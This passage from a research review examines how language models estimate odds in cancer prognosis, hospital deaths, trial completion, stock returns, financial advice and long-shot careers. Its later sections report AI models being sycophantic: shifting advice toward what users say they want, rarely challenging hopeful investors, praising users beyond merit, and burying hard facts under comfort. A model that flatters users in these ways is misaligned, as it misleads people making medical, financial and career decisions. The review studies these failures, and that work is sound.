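| Prostate cancer, MSK-CHORD | 5.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Lung cancer, MSK-CHORD | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Pancreatic cancer, Providence | 2.9 years | 2.8 years |
| Colorectal cancer, Providence | 7.7 years | 6.5 years |

These errors are large for both methods, given that the records follow the average lung cancer patient in MSK-CHORD for only 2.5 years. The errors are also partly estimates, because many patients were still alive when the records ended and the researchers had to estimate when they would die.

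GPT-5.6-Sol was worse than the forest at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups, as measured by the c-index, a version of the AUC for survival times. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, both methods scored 0.70 when given only how advanced the cancer was. With all the other facts added, the forest rose to 0.76 but GPT-5.6-Sol only to 0.72. GPT-5.6-Sol seems to have estimated roughly how long people live at each stage, but to have made less use of each patient's other details than the forest did. The difference between the two methods was smaller in Providence.

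GPT-5.6-Sol's average survival curve stayed close to the real one for about three years in MSK-CHORD and five years in Providence, then fell too low. For nearly all the cancers in both groups, the model increasingly underestimated survival at longer horizons, while the forest's errors went in both directions. Part of the model's error comes from the question, which stopped at ten years, so the model couldn't give a long enough estimate for a patient who lived fifteen. But that limit doesn't explain why its survival probabilities were too low within the ten years.

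The paper contradicts itself about calibration. Its discussion calls the model "well-calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence", but the supplementary table shows that the model failed the calibration test for all five cancers in both groups, and the results section agrees with the table. The test checks, for example, whether about 10% of patients die while their predicted chance of being alive is still above 90%. With samples this large, even a modest error can cause a failure. The forest passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but only one in Providence.

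### Deaths and complications in hospital

Pessimistic errors can be much larger when the bad outcome is rare. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, built on Qwen3.5-9B, that gives probabilities directly instead of writing an answer. The model used what doctors knew 24 hours after a patient's admission to estimate the risk that the patient would die in hospital. Its average estimate was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died.

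The same model ranked patients very well, with an AUC of 0.93, against 0.90 for a standard statistical model trained on hospital records, though its ranking may have benefited from earlier training on clinical notes from the same database. A simple correction, fitted to between 50 and 200 patients with known outcomes, cut the average calibration error from 28.6 percentage points to 0.7. A hospital could make that correction from its own records, but a patient asking a chatbot at home could not. Badly calibrated forecasts can still be useful. Ren and colleagues found that, on many tasks, models' forecasts were more accurate the closer they were to 0 or 100%, so a hospital could leave the less certain cases to a doctor.

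Publicly available chatbots have made similar errors. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* (Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on the records of 100 patients at a hospital in Athens: ChatGPT, the paid ChatGPT Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and a system that looked up European treatment guidelines before answering. Each system predicted how severe a patient's course would be on a seven-level scale. ChatGPT's predictions didn't differ significantly from what happened. DeepSeek and ChatGPT Plus predicted worse outcomes than patients had, and the guideline system tended to predict long hospital stays.

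The researchers also checked predictions of critical outcomes, meaning intensive care, a breathing tube or death in hospital. The reported percentages imply that 12 of the 100 patients had a critical outcome, and that all four systems predicted too many.

| System | Patients predicted to have a critical outcome | Of these, patients who had one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 | 8 |
| Guideline system | 28 | 6 |
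| DeepSeek | 45 | 10 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59 | 12 |

In an emergency, missing a dying patient is worse than raising a false alarm, so the systems may have predicted critical outcomes to which they assigned a low probability. The gap between the two versions of ChatGPT is harder to explain, because the paper lists the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, for both. Account settings or random variation may have caused it, and a patient would have no way to tell.

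In an older study, GPT-4o was far too pessimistic about survival and GPT-4 was about right. *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy* (Lehmann, Vychopen and colleagues, 2025) examined an emergency operation in which surgeons remove part of the skull to relieve pressure after a severe stroke. Of 100 patients in Leipzig, 74 survived to leave hospital. The column headings in the paper's table of predictions appear to be swapped. If they are switched back to match the paper's sensitivity figures, GPT-4o predicted only 34 survivors and GPT-4 predicted 75. When the researchers supplied treatment guidelines and trial results, GPT-4o's figure rose to 64 and GPT-4's to 78.

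These totals are only a rough guide to how pessimistic the models were. Each model answered three times, and the researchers decided after seeing the outcomes how many "yes" answers should count as a prediction of survival. But they counted GPT-4o as predicting survival if even one of its three answers was "yes", and it still predicted fewer than half the actual number.

The researchers also asked the models whether patients would avoid both death and the most severe level of disability. The models' answers were "no" 87–100% of the time and had no significant relationship with what happened. About 40% of the patients died within a year, so "no" was correct for at least that share at one year.

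### Cancer trials that stop early

The four models in Fezzi's audit underestimated the completion rate of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials, which was 75.4%. The average forecasts and Brier scores in the table come from prompts that included the number of patients enrolled, and the AUCs come from prompts that left it out.

| Model | Average forecast of completion | Brier score | AUC on the 675 trials | AUC on 136 later trials |
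|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Predicting a 75.4% chance for every trial would have given a Brier score of 0.185. Three of the models beat this baseline even though their predictions were too pessimistic. DeepSeek did worse because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials.

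Trials often stop for reasons unrelated to how well the drug works, so a model that forecasts a low chance of completion may not be predicting that the drug will fail. Among the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset, the most common recorded reason was trouble recruiting patients, at 28%. Another 17% stopped for administrative, business or funding reasons. Only 16% cited the drug's efficacy or the futility of continuing, and 8% cited safety. When Fezzi kept only the stops for efficacy or futility and excluded the rest, including those for safety, the completion rate rose to 94%, and none of the models' uncorrected forecasts beat a constant forecast.

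The registry's enrollment figures also partly revealed which trials had stopped. For a stopped trial, the figure is the number of patients who had joined before it stopped, not the number planned. The typical stopped trial had enrolled about half its target, while the typical completed trial had met it. The ratio of actual to planned enrollment distinguished stopped from completed trials with an AUC of 0.755, better than a statistical model that used all the recorded design information (0.716). Planned enrollment alone did not help distinguish them. The language models relied on the enrollment figure much less than the statistical model did, and their AUCs fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 when Fezzi removed it.

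The models had also memorized many of the trials. Fezzi removed the titles and registration numbers and asked each model to identify each trial from its design. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registration number for 69% of trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. When Fezzi gave the models only the registration number and title, they ranked the trials almost as well as they did from the full design.

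The models' recall was biased toward failure. Of the trials that a model recalled as stopped, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had been completed. We would expect the opposite bias if failures were missing from the training data, and in small tests in VCBench, models did recognize successful founders more often. Wrongly recalling completed trials as stopped could explain some of the low forecasts.

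Fezzi tested the models' skill without memory on 136 trials whose outcomes entered the registry after GPT-5.5's training cutoff of December 1, 2025. Claude and GPT-5.5 still did better than chance, but the results for Gemini and DeepSeek were consistent with guessing. Claude has a later cutoff and could have seen 93 of these outcomes, but memory probably doesn't explain its lead over GPT-5.5, which was only 0.01 on those 93 trials and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. The 0.24 figure is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped.

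For the 136 later trials, the audit reports only how well the models ranked them, so it doesn't establish whether models are also too pessimistic about trials they can't remember. About 74% of these trials were completed, and Fezzi released every reply, so another researcher could compare the models' average forecasts with that rate.

### The benefits of treatment

Models are too optimistic about a treatment when they read research papers that oversell it. Researchers call this overselling spin, and it adds to the bias from the unpublished failures described earlier. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used summaries of 30 cancer trials. Each summary made the treatment sound beneficial, although it had no statistically significant effect on the trial's main outcome. An earlier team had rewritten each summary without the spin. For example, one rewrite replaced the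 claim that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative with the conclusion that it was not more effective.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points it had added to human experts' ratings in the earlier study. The models also passed the spin on when they rewrote the summaries in plain language. Three models judged these rewrites and rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the source had contained spin. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain a study could therefore receive the exaggeration without the technical details that might reveal it.

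Spin affected the models' ratings even when they could recognize it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether a summary contained spin 97% of the time, but spin still raised its ratings. The experiment doesn't show how far models' stated success rates would be from the actual rates, because the models tested are old and a rating out of ten is not a probability.

A more direct test would compare the success rate a chatbot gives for a treatment with the rate in a registry. None of the studies discussed here did this for surgery or fertility treatment. *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) currently able to provide evidence-based scientific responses* asked nine chatbots how to improve the results of embryo transfer, a step in fertility treatment, and found that only three of their 19 recommendations had good evidence behind them. For surgery, the review *Perioperative Risk Stratification with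 AI-Powered Chatbots* found no study that had used a chatbot with the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool or with heart or frailty assessments. It also found that specialized medical language models could predict complications from clinical notes, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.87, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

Mental health research has the same gap. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and classified only five as concerning prognosis. Of these, three used written case descriptions, one used social media posts, one used information collected directly from individuals, and none used clinical records.

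### What chatbots tell patients about prognosis

Most of these studies gave models a medical record and asked for a prediction. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what a patient would read. It put 53 questions about lung cancer to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, using models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five health professionals, who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, judged 64 of the 265 answers unsafe, including 5 from Gemini and 20 from DeepSeek.

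Thirteen of the unsafe answers were too certain about a patient's prognosis or chance of a cure, and ten gave unsupported or inaccurate figures. The researchers didn't compare the chatbots' figures with survival data, so the study can't show whether the chatbots were too hopeful. The raters could mark an answer unsafe for making patients feel hopeless or for playing down their need for professional care.

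The chatbots did best on survival times and survival rates, where 13% of answers were unsafe, compared with 38% for questions about recurrence and spread. Published figures may make questions about survival easier. But the raters also wanted answers to express uncertainty and refer patients to a doctor, and an answer can do both and still give a survival rate that is 20 percentage points too low.

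### Doctors' and patients' own expectations

Some studies support doctors' reputation for being too optimistic about how long patients will live. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* describes a study in which six radiation oncologists estimated survival for 739 patients and tended to be too optimistic. In another study, doctors overestimated survival by an average of three months. Ten doctors in *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of the Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees* estimated an average of 7.9 months for patients who had lived 5.9. After using a statistical tool, they lowered their average estimate to 6.9 months.

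Other doctors have been pessimistic or about right. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists underestimated survival for 43.5% of 200 patients and overestimated it for 23%. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* found that oncologists' predictions for 102 patients with incurable cancer were well calibrated, with half the patients living at least as long as predicted. The oncologists made these predictions by estimating how long half of a group of similar patients would live. Taking this outside view, described earlier, may have helped, but one study can't establish that.

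If a chatbot predicts a shorter survival time than a patient's doctor does, the patient can't assume that the chatbot's estimate is the wrong one.

Patients often expect too much. *Fertility clinics have a duty of care towards patients* reports that people having IVF (in vitro fertilization) overestimate their chances even after a clinic has told them the success rate, because they believe they can beat the odds. Many clinics cover their waiting room walls with baby pictures and birth announcements, while people whose treatment failed remain largely invisible, so survivorship bias again affects people who already know the base rate.

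Stories may also change decisions without changing the stated odds. In *Influence of Anecdotes of IVF Success on Treatment Decision Making*, 606 women in Australia imagined having had six failed IVF cycles and a less than 5% chance of success if they continued. Women who read one story of success and one of failure were more willing to try again than women who read neither, but they didn't rate success as any more likely. An assistant could give a patient the right success rate and still encourage another attempt by adding a story.

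### Why medicine may differ from business

Models might do better in medicine partly because the base rates are easier to find. A founder selling software to dentists may have no published failure rate, but a cancer patient can look up survival by type and stage. People considering IVF can use OPIS, an online calculator with about 3,000 users a month.

Published figures can still mislead, especially when they are old or describe different patients. Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon (2023), in *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, found that updating the formulas behind OPIS, which used data from 1999 to 2009, made their estimates more accurate for recent patients. In *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, the PREDICT calculator's average predicted five-year survival was 81.6%, but only 74.4% of the women survived that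 long. Among women with five or more other illnesses, actual survival was little more than half the predicted figure. An assistant that relied on this calculator would overstate many older women's chances of survival.

Good statistics should make a model more accurate, but they don't explain why its remaining errors would be pessimistic. Post-training that rewards caution could explain this by pushing a model's stated risks upward, but that is a guess, because none of these studies compared a pretrained model with its post-trained version. Cautious wording is also different from a pessimistic estimate, since a chatbot can tell every patient to see a doctor and still give accurate odds.

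Reporting bias could have the same effect if people write more about complications than about routine recoveries. This would fit MedJev's estimates, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

A third possible explanation, which isn't specific to medicine, is that models give probabilities too close to 50% when they are uncertain. They would then underestimate the chance of success when success is common and overestimate it when success is rare. This could explain why MedJev overestimated a 2.6% risk of death, and why Fezzi's models forecast completion rates of 66–71% when 75% of trials were completed. It would also lead models to overestimate a startup's chance of becoming a very large company. The Survprompt results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated long-term survival for nearly all five cancers, but most people with lung or pancreatic cancer die within a few years,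 so estimates too close to 50% should have been too high for them.

IVF would help separate these explanations, because it is a medical treatment that usually fails. *Predicting Live Birth, Preterm Delivery, and Low Birth Weight* reported 23.4 live births per 100 cycles, based on more than 163,000 cycles between 2003 and 2007. Researchers could describe patients from a current registry to a model and compare its average estimate with the actual live birth rate. An estimate that was too high, such as 35%, would suggest that the model shifts its estimates toward 50% or is influenced by success stories. One that was too low, such as 15%, would suggest that models are pessimistic about medicine even when success is rare.

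## Forecasts and advice on investments and careers

Someone who asks an assistant whether to buy a stock needs a forecast and a judgment about how much money to risk. Several studies have found that models forecast gains that are too large or too frequent, while their advice is cautious in some respects and risky in others. For careers, there is good data on how often people succeed, but little on whether models estimate those rates accurately.

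### How often investors fail

Most day traders, who buy and sell the same asset within a day, lose money. *Do Individual Day Traders Make Money?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2004) examined trading records from Taiwan and found that more than eight in ten day traders lost money in a typical six-month period. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), by the same group, estimated that fewer than 1% could reliably make a profit after costs. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2020) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazilian stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. More than nine in ten quit before trading on 300 days. Of the 1,551 who continued, 97% lost money and only about 1% earned more than the minimum wage.

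Professional fund managers also usually fail, in the sense that their funds do worse than the market. S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly compares active funds, whose managers choose which stocks to buy, with market indexes. About 65% of US funds that invest in large companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2024, and about 90% did worse over the 15 years to the end of 2024. The comparison includes funds that closed during the period, which avoids survivorship bias. But a fund that earns 8% a year when the index earns 9% has still made money for its investors. A user who reads "90% of active funds fail" in an assistant's answer could therefore greatly overestimate the chance of losing money.

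Individual stocks are riskier than the market as a whole. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that about four in seven US stocks since 1926 earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. The best 4% of companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over government debt. The average return can therefore be high even when most stocks do poorly, so a model could be right about the average return and wrong about how many stocks do poorly, or vice versa.

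### Forecasts of stock returns

The best-known test of average forecasts used GPT-4o, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave the model up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns, without the stock's name, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Across 10,000 cases, the average forecast was 2.2%. The stocks had returned an average of 1.4% a month in the data the model was given, and they returned an average of 1.15% in the month it was forecasting. Compounded over a year, 2.2% a month is about 30%, and 1.15% a month is about 15%.

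The 2025 version of the paper used a smaller sample of 485 usable forecasts and found a similar gap. GPT-4o forecast 2.0%, compared with a past average of 1.38% and an actual return of 1.12%. Only the difference from the past average was statistically significant. GPT-4o's mean forecast for the average monthly return over the next ten years was 4.11%. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $126,000 in ten years, compared with about $5,200 at the past average.

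These forecasts were too high on average, but GPT-4o did not greatly understate the risk of a bad month. It also gave a low and a high figure for returns, with a 10% chance of a return below the low figure and a 10% chance of one above the high figure. In the smaller sample, 11.4% of returns fell below the low figure and 19.3% exceeded the high one. GPT-4o's main error about extreme outcomes was underestimating how often stocks make very large gains.

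GPT-4o also expected recent trends to continue, which researchers call extrapolation. In 1,283 contests that people had also entered, Chen and colleagues had it rank ten stocks by their likely return over the next week, using the previous 12 weeks of returns. The latest week's return had about three times as much weight as the previous week's in people's rankings, and more than ten times as much in GPT-4o's. Stocks that had just risen tended to do slightly worse the following week, so GPT-4o's rankings were, if anything, backwards. GPT-4o still extrapolated on data from after its training cutoff, and even on simulated market returns that the researchers had designed to reverse direction from month to month.

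The researchers found similar extrapolation in market forecasts by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports it in monthly forecasts for individual stocks. A model that extrapolates will be too optimistic after a rise and too pessimistic after a fall. An investor who asks about a stock because it has just doubled is therefore more likely to get a forecast that is too optimistic.

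The format of the data can also reverse the direction of the error. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o a chart of monthly returns, its forecasts were above the past average. When they showed it a chart of prices for the same stocks, its forecasts were below that average. The two sets of forecasts differed by 1.76 percentage points a month, more than the original optimistic error. A user who uploads a screenshot of a price chart may therefore get a more pessimistic answer than one who pastes in a column of returns.

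### Newer models still predict too many gains

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much more recent models in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* and let them look up prices, indicators and news before forecasting. The 396 forecasts covered S&P 500 companies over periods from one day to about six months, starting between May 2025 and June 2026. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 each predicted a gain about 70% of the time, but only 51% of the stocks rose.

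The models predicted the right direction 78–82% of the time. Together with the share of rises they predicted, this implies that they foresaw nearly all of the rises but wrongly predicted a rise in about 40% of the cases where the stock fell. Accuracy would be lower in ordinary use because the researchers kept only cases where the evidence available at the time supported the outcome.

Like the labels in VCBench, these predictions don't show the probabilities behind them. A forecaster who correctly gave every stock a 51% chance of rising could predict a gain every time. Chen and colleagues compared average forecasts with average returns, which is a better test of optimism, though they used older models.

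Guo and colleagues also criticize the models for predicting moves that were too small, typically about 40% of the actual move. But a good forecast of an uncertain return should usually be smaller than the return. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%, its expected return is zero. The paper's scoring system gives a forecast of zero no points, but gives a forecast of +5% an average of 50 out of 100. The system is not a proper scoring rule for expected returns, and it rewards bold forecasts that could mislead an investor.

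### Replies to hopeful investors

Investors often bring an assistant an argument for buying a stock rather than a table of returns. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026) had the assistant version of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, reply to posts from the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets. They then had a language model read each conversation and measured how the assistant's reply changed the probability that model gave to the stock going up.

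The AI replies raised that probability by about 3 percentage points on average, while the replies people had posted lowered it by about 23. Most of the gap therefore comes from people's skepticism, and the AI's main failing, if it was one, was rarely challenging users. The AI replies were more hopeful than the human ones even when the original post expected the stock to fall, so agreement with the user can't fully explain the difference. Telling the model to answer as a professional investor removed only about 14% of the gap.

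The researchers also generated replies with the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, and these were consistently less hopeful than the assistant's. This suggests that post-training can make a model sound more optimistic, and it is more direct evidence than OptimismBench provides, but it comes from one old model. The study doesn't show which replies were closer to the truth, because the people on r/wallstreetbets could have been too negative and the researchers measured the tone of conversations, not stated chances of losing money.

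### Saving more and buying more stocks

Newer models seem to give much more cautious advice when people ask about their finances as a whole. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues at MIT and Stanford asked about 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send to an assistant about spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from the age of 22, through pay rises, job losses and changes in the stock market.

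GPT-5.2 mentioned cash reserves, such as an emergency fund, in 83% of its replies, although only 6% of users had mentioned them. It recommended high-yield savings accounts in 59% of replies and bonds in 54%. The typical simulated person reached retirement with more than $1 million. GPT-5.2 usually recommended that retirees withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, a limit the researchers consider too low. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice.

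In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, Blumberg (2026) reports that De Silva attributes the emphasis on saving to training texts, many of which describe how most people don't save enough. If that explanation is right, training texts can also make advice more cautious. Stock losses may go unreported, but warnings about retiring without savings are common.

The same advice would also put more of most people's savings into stocks. A third of the people surveyed owned no stocks, and the rest held about 40% of their savings in them. If they followed GPT-5.2's advice, more than 99% would own stocks at some point, with an average share of about 65%. Most of this money would go into diversified funds, so they would not rely on picking individual winning stocks, which is unlikely to succeed. Choukhmane and colleagues regard the change as an improvement for most people, since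 economic theory generally implies that people far from retirement should own stocks.

Older models gave riskier advice. For *Biased echoes* (PLOS One, 2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000. The hypothetical investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. They compared the recommended portfolios with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets.

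The assistants put more than 93% of the money invested in stocks into US companies, compared with 59% for the world fund. On average, more than half of each portfolio went into individual stocks or actively managed funds. Active funds often do worse than an index, a well-known base rate that the advice doesn't reflect. About 95% of the replies included a disclaimer, such as telling users to do their own research. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested later, also recommended portfolios riskier than the world fund.

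Riskier portfolios don't always do worse. Over the following 18 months, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini earned about as much for their level of risk as the world fund did, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's and Gemini's results largely to a boom in technology stocks, and a different 18 months could have given the opposite result.

Newer models may give better advice, but the questions were also different. Winder and colleagues asked for a table of investments with their ticker symbols, which encourages a model to name particular stocks. People in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey described their lives and asked what to do.

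### How an optimistic forecast can lead to cautious advice

A recommendation depends on the size of the possible loss and how much the investor can bear, as well as on the forecast. In a standard simplified model from economics, the best share of savings to hold in stocks is

(expected stock return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns).

An adviser who forecasts higher stock returns can still recommend holding less in stocks, if that adviser is more averse to risk. Suppose stock returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, so their variance is 0.04. Each adviser calculates the share to hold in stocks by dividing the extra return expected over a savings account by risk aversion times variance. A realistic adviser who expects stocks to earn 4 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and uses a risk aversion of 2, recommends 0.04 / (2 × 0.04), or 50%.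 An optimistic adviser who expects 8 points more, but uses a risk aversion of 8, recommends 0.08 / (8 × 0.04), or 25%.

So nobody can work out a model's forecast from its advice alone. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2's advice implies a risk aversion of about 5, which they call moderate, but their calculation assumes that the model's forecast of returns is realistic. If GPT-5.2 forecast that stocks would beat safe assets by twice as much as the researchers assumed, the same advice would imply a risk aversion of about 10 by the simple formula.

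A model may also give cautious advice without making any forecast, by repeating rules such as "save three to six months of expenses" or "withdraw no more than 4% a year". Much of the caution about retirement spending depended on how the question was asked. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the users' messages with a detailed prompt containing expected returns and a request for professional advice, the share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell from more than 85% to about 9%.

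A model's recommendations can also depart from its forecasts for bad reasons. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), GPT models chose between a stock and a bond over several rounds, seeing an unrelated image before each choice. Pleasant images made them more likely to choose the stock but barely changed their estimates of the probability that it was a good one. One model put that probability at 80% and still chose the bond after an unpleasant image. A cautious investor could reasonably choose the bond, but an unrelated image shouldn't affect the decision. The effect was almost 90% smaller in the GPT-5.4 models than in the older ones.

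A cautious recommendation is therefore not evidence of an accurate forecast. A user who is told to keep most of their money in savings and to expect 25% a year on the rest may later decide to ignore the advice about savings.

### Careers with long odds

Some risky career choices have good enough records to check a model's estimates against. Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues (2019), in *The 10,000 PhDs Project at the University of Toronto*, searched the internet for the jobs of 10,886 people who had earned a PhD there between 2000 and 2015. By 2016, 26% were tenure-track professors, in posts that were permanent or could become permanent. Many of the other 74% never wanted an academic career, so the success rate among those who did must have been higher than 26%, but the study can't show by how much.

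The chances of a career in professional sport are much lower. According to the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most US college sport, NFL teams draft fewer than 2% of eligible college football players. For men's basketball and the NBA, the figure is about 1%, though more players find paid work abroad or in lower leagues. About 7% of high school football players go on to play in college, so a high school player's chance of reaching the NFL is roughly one in a thousand. An assistant that gave a 16-year-old the college figure would overstate their chances more than tenfold.

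Williams, Lacasa and Latora (2019), in *Quantifying and predicting success in show business*, examined the careers of more than two million actors in the film database IMDb and found that nearly 70% had worked in only one year. This understates how often aspiring actors fail, because the database leaves out those who never got a credit.

None of the studies described here compares the odds a model gives for succeeding in a career with how often people who tried it succeeded. OpenEstimate, a benchmark discussed later, includes salary estimates, but these concern what people earn, not their chance of getting the job. It is therefore unknown whether models overstate the chance of becoming a professor or an actor, though the records needed to find out already exist for some careers.

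### Advice about leaving a job

*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) is the closest study, and it examines how models behave when people ask about major decisions. The researchers wrote 100 questions, including 20 about quitting a job and others about ending a relationship, having children, moving abroad and making large investments. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat.

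In the first experiment, the models chose an answer on a five-point scale from "yes" to "no", and the researchers then pressured them. Most models were sycophantic, moving toward "yes" when the user wrote "I want to do it. Agree with me." Almost all moved toward "no" when the user didn't want to do it, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat did so more than 70% of the time.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o judged whether the models' written replies were safe. It counted asking questions and offering several perspectives as safe, and telling the user what to do as unsafe. All five models scored 100% on the questions about quitting a job. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest overall score, 90%, partly because it told users to leave clearly abusive partners and advised against clearly unsound investments. A low score could therefore reflect good advice. GPT-4o also judged its own replies and rated them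 99.7% safe.

The models differed more in how many questions they asked before advising. DeepSeek-Chat asked six or more questions in 61% of its replies, while GPT-4o asked none in 42% of its replies. Asking about savings or job offers could help an assistant find the right reference class, but the researchers counted the questions without checking whether the answers would have improved an estimate.

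The study didn't require the models to estimate the chance that quitting would work out, and it didn't track anyone who had quit. A reply that discussed burnout carefully could have scored 100% without mentioning how long it might take to find another job. Checking the odds would also require defining failure, for example as six months without work, a lower salary or regret about the decision.

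## From the estimate to the advice the user reads

An assistant may correctly estimate that a founder's company has an 80% chance of closing within ten years and still not make this clear to the founder. Its reply could omit the estimate, replace it with a word like "challenging", or surround it with praise for the idea. Even if the reply states the figure plainly, the assistant may abandon it when the founder objects.

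### Leaving out the failure rate

None of the studies described here measures how often assistants mention a failure rate without being asked, so it is unclear how often they leave it out. Researchers could easily measure this by sending the founder's question to several assistants a few hundred times and counting the replies that give a figure.

The closest evidence is about replies that offer comfort instead of help. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, wrote 230 messages to an assistant and collected replies from 18 models. In 130 of the messages, a hard fact, such as an eligibility rule that excludes the user, makes the obvious answer wrong. The researchers judged whether each reply would still be a useful answer without its purely supportive sentences.

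On these 130 messages, GPT-4o mini's replies failed the test 32% of the time and GPT-4o's 17%. Their successors, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, failed 2% and 0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed once. Across all the models, failures were more common on questions about careers (13%) than about money (4%).

However, a reply can pass this test without mentioning any failure rate, because a detailed launch plan still contains plenty of useful advice without its kind words. A low chance of success also doesn't rule out a plan the way a hard fact can, so omitting the odds is a less obvious fault. The newest models' low scores therefore don't show that they tell founders the odds.

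### Turning a number into a word

An assistant that does mention the risk may describe it in words, such as "Your company is likely to close," which is true but vague. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, "likely" covers 66% to 100%, so the same sentence would fit a founder facing a 70% risk and one facing 95%.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine models choose words to express probabilities. Each model saw 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer, and picked one of seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The underlying probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. The researchers compared each probability with the middle of the range that experts assign to the chosen term.

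GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, while those of seven other models, most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. If the experts' ranges were the same as the climate panel's, even the best possible choices would have been off by about 6 points, because seven terms can't exactly match ten different probabilities. In that case, GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as it could have.

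All nine models tended to choose terms that overstated the probability, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. Like a positive Skew, this would make an assistant overstate both a founder's chance of success and the chance of failure.

The models did worse when they had to describe how certain an estimate was. They mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimate had the precision of a 50-case sample or a 950-case sample. A founder who reads "somewhat certain" can't tell whether the 80% comes from a handful of companies or a large survey. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the probability and sample size directly, the models' choices didn't improve, so the difficulty seems to be finding the right word rather than reading the data.

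The fixed list probably made the task easier than giving ordinary advice. An assistant writing freely can call a plan "ambitious" or "not without risk", and no panel of experts has assigned those phrases a probability range. One founder might read "challenging" as a 40% chance of failure and another as 90%.

### Praise and sympathy

Praise tells the founder nothing about the plan if good and bad plans receive it equally often.

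Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how well praise matches merit by scoring the praise in each reply and subtracting the amount that the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's likely ability. A five-year-old deserves more praise than an engineer for solving a simple sum. The table shows how often four models praised users too much, with and without a request for an opinion.

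| Model | User's contribution alone | Followed by "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

(The paper also gives GPT-5.4 an overall rate of 15.1%, which doesn't fit these two figures.)

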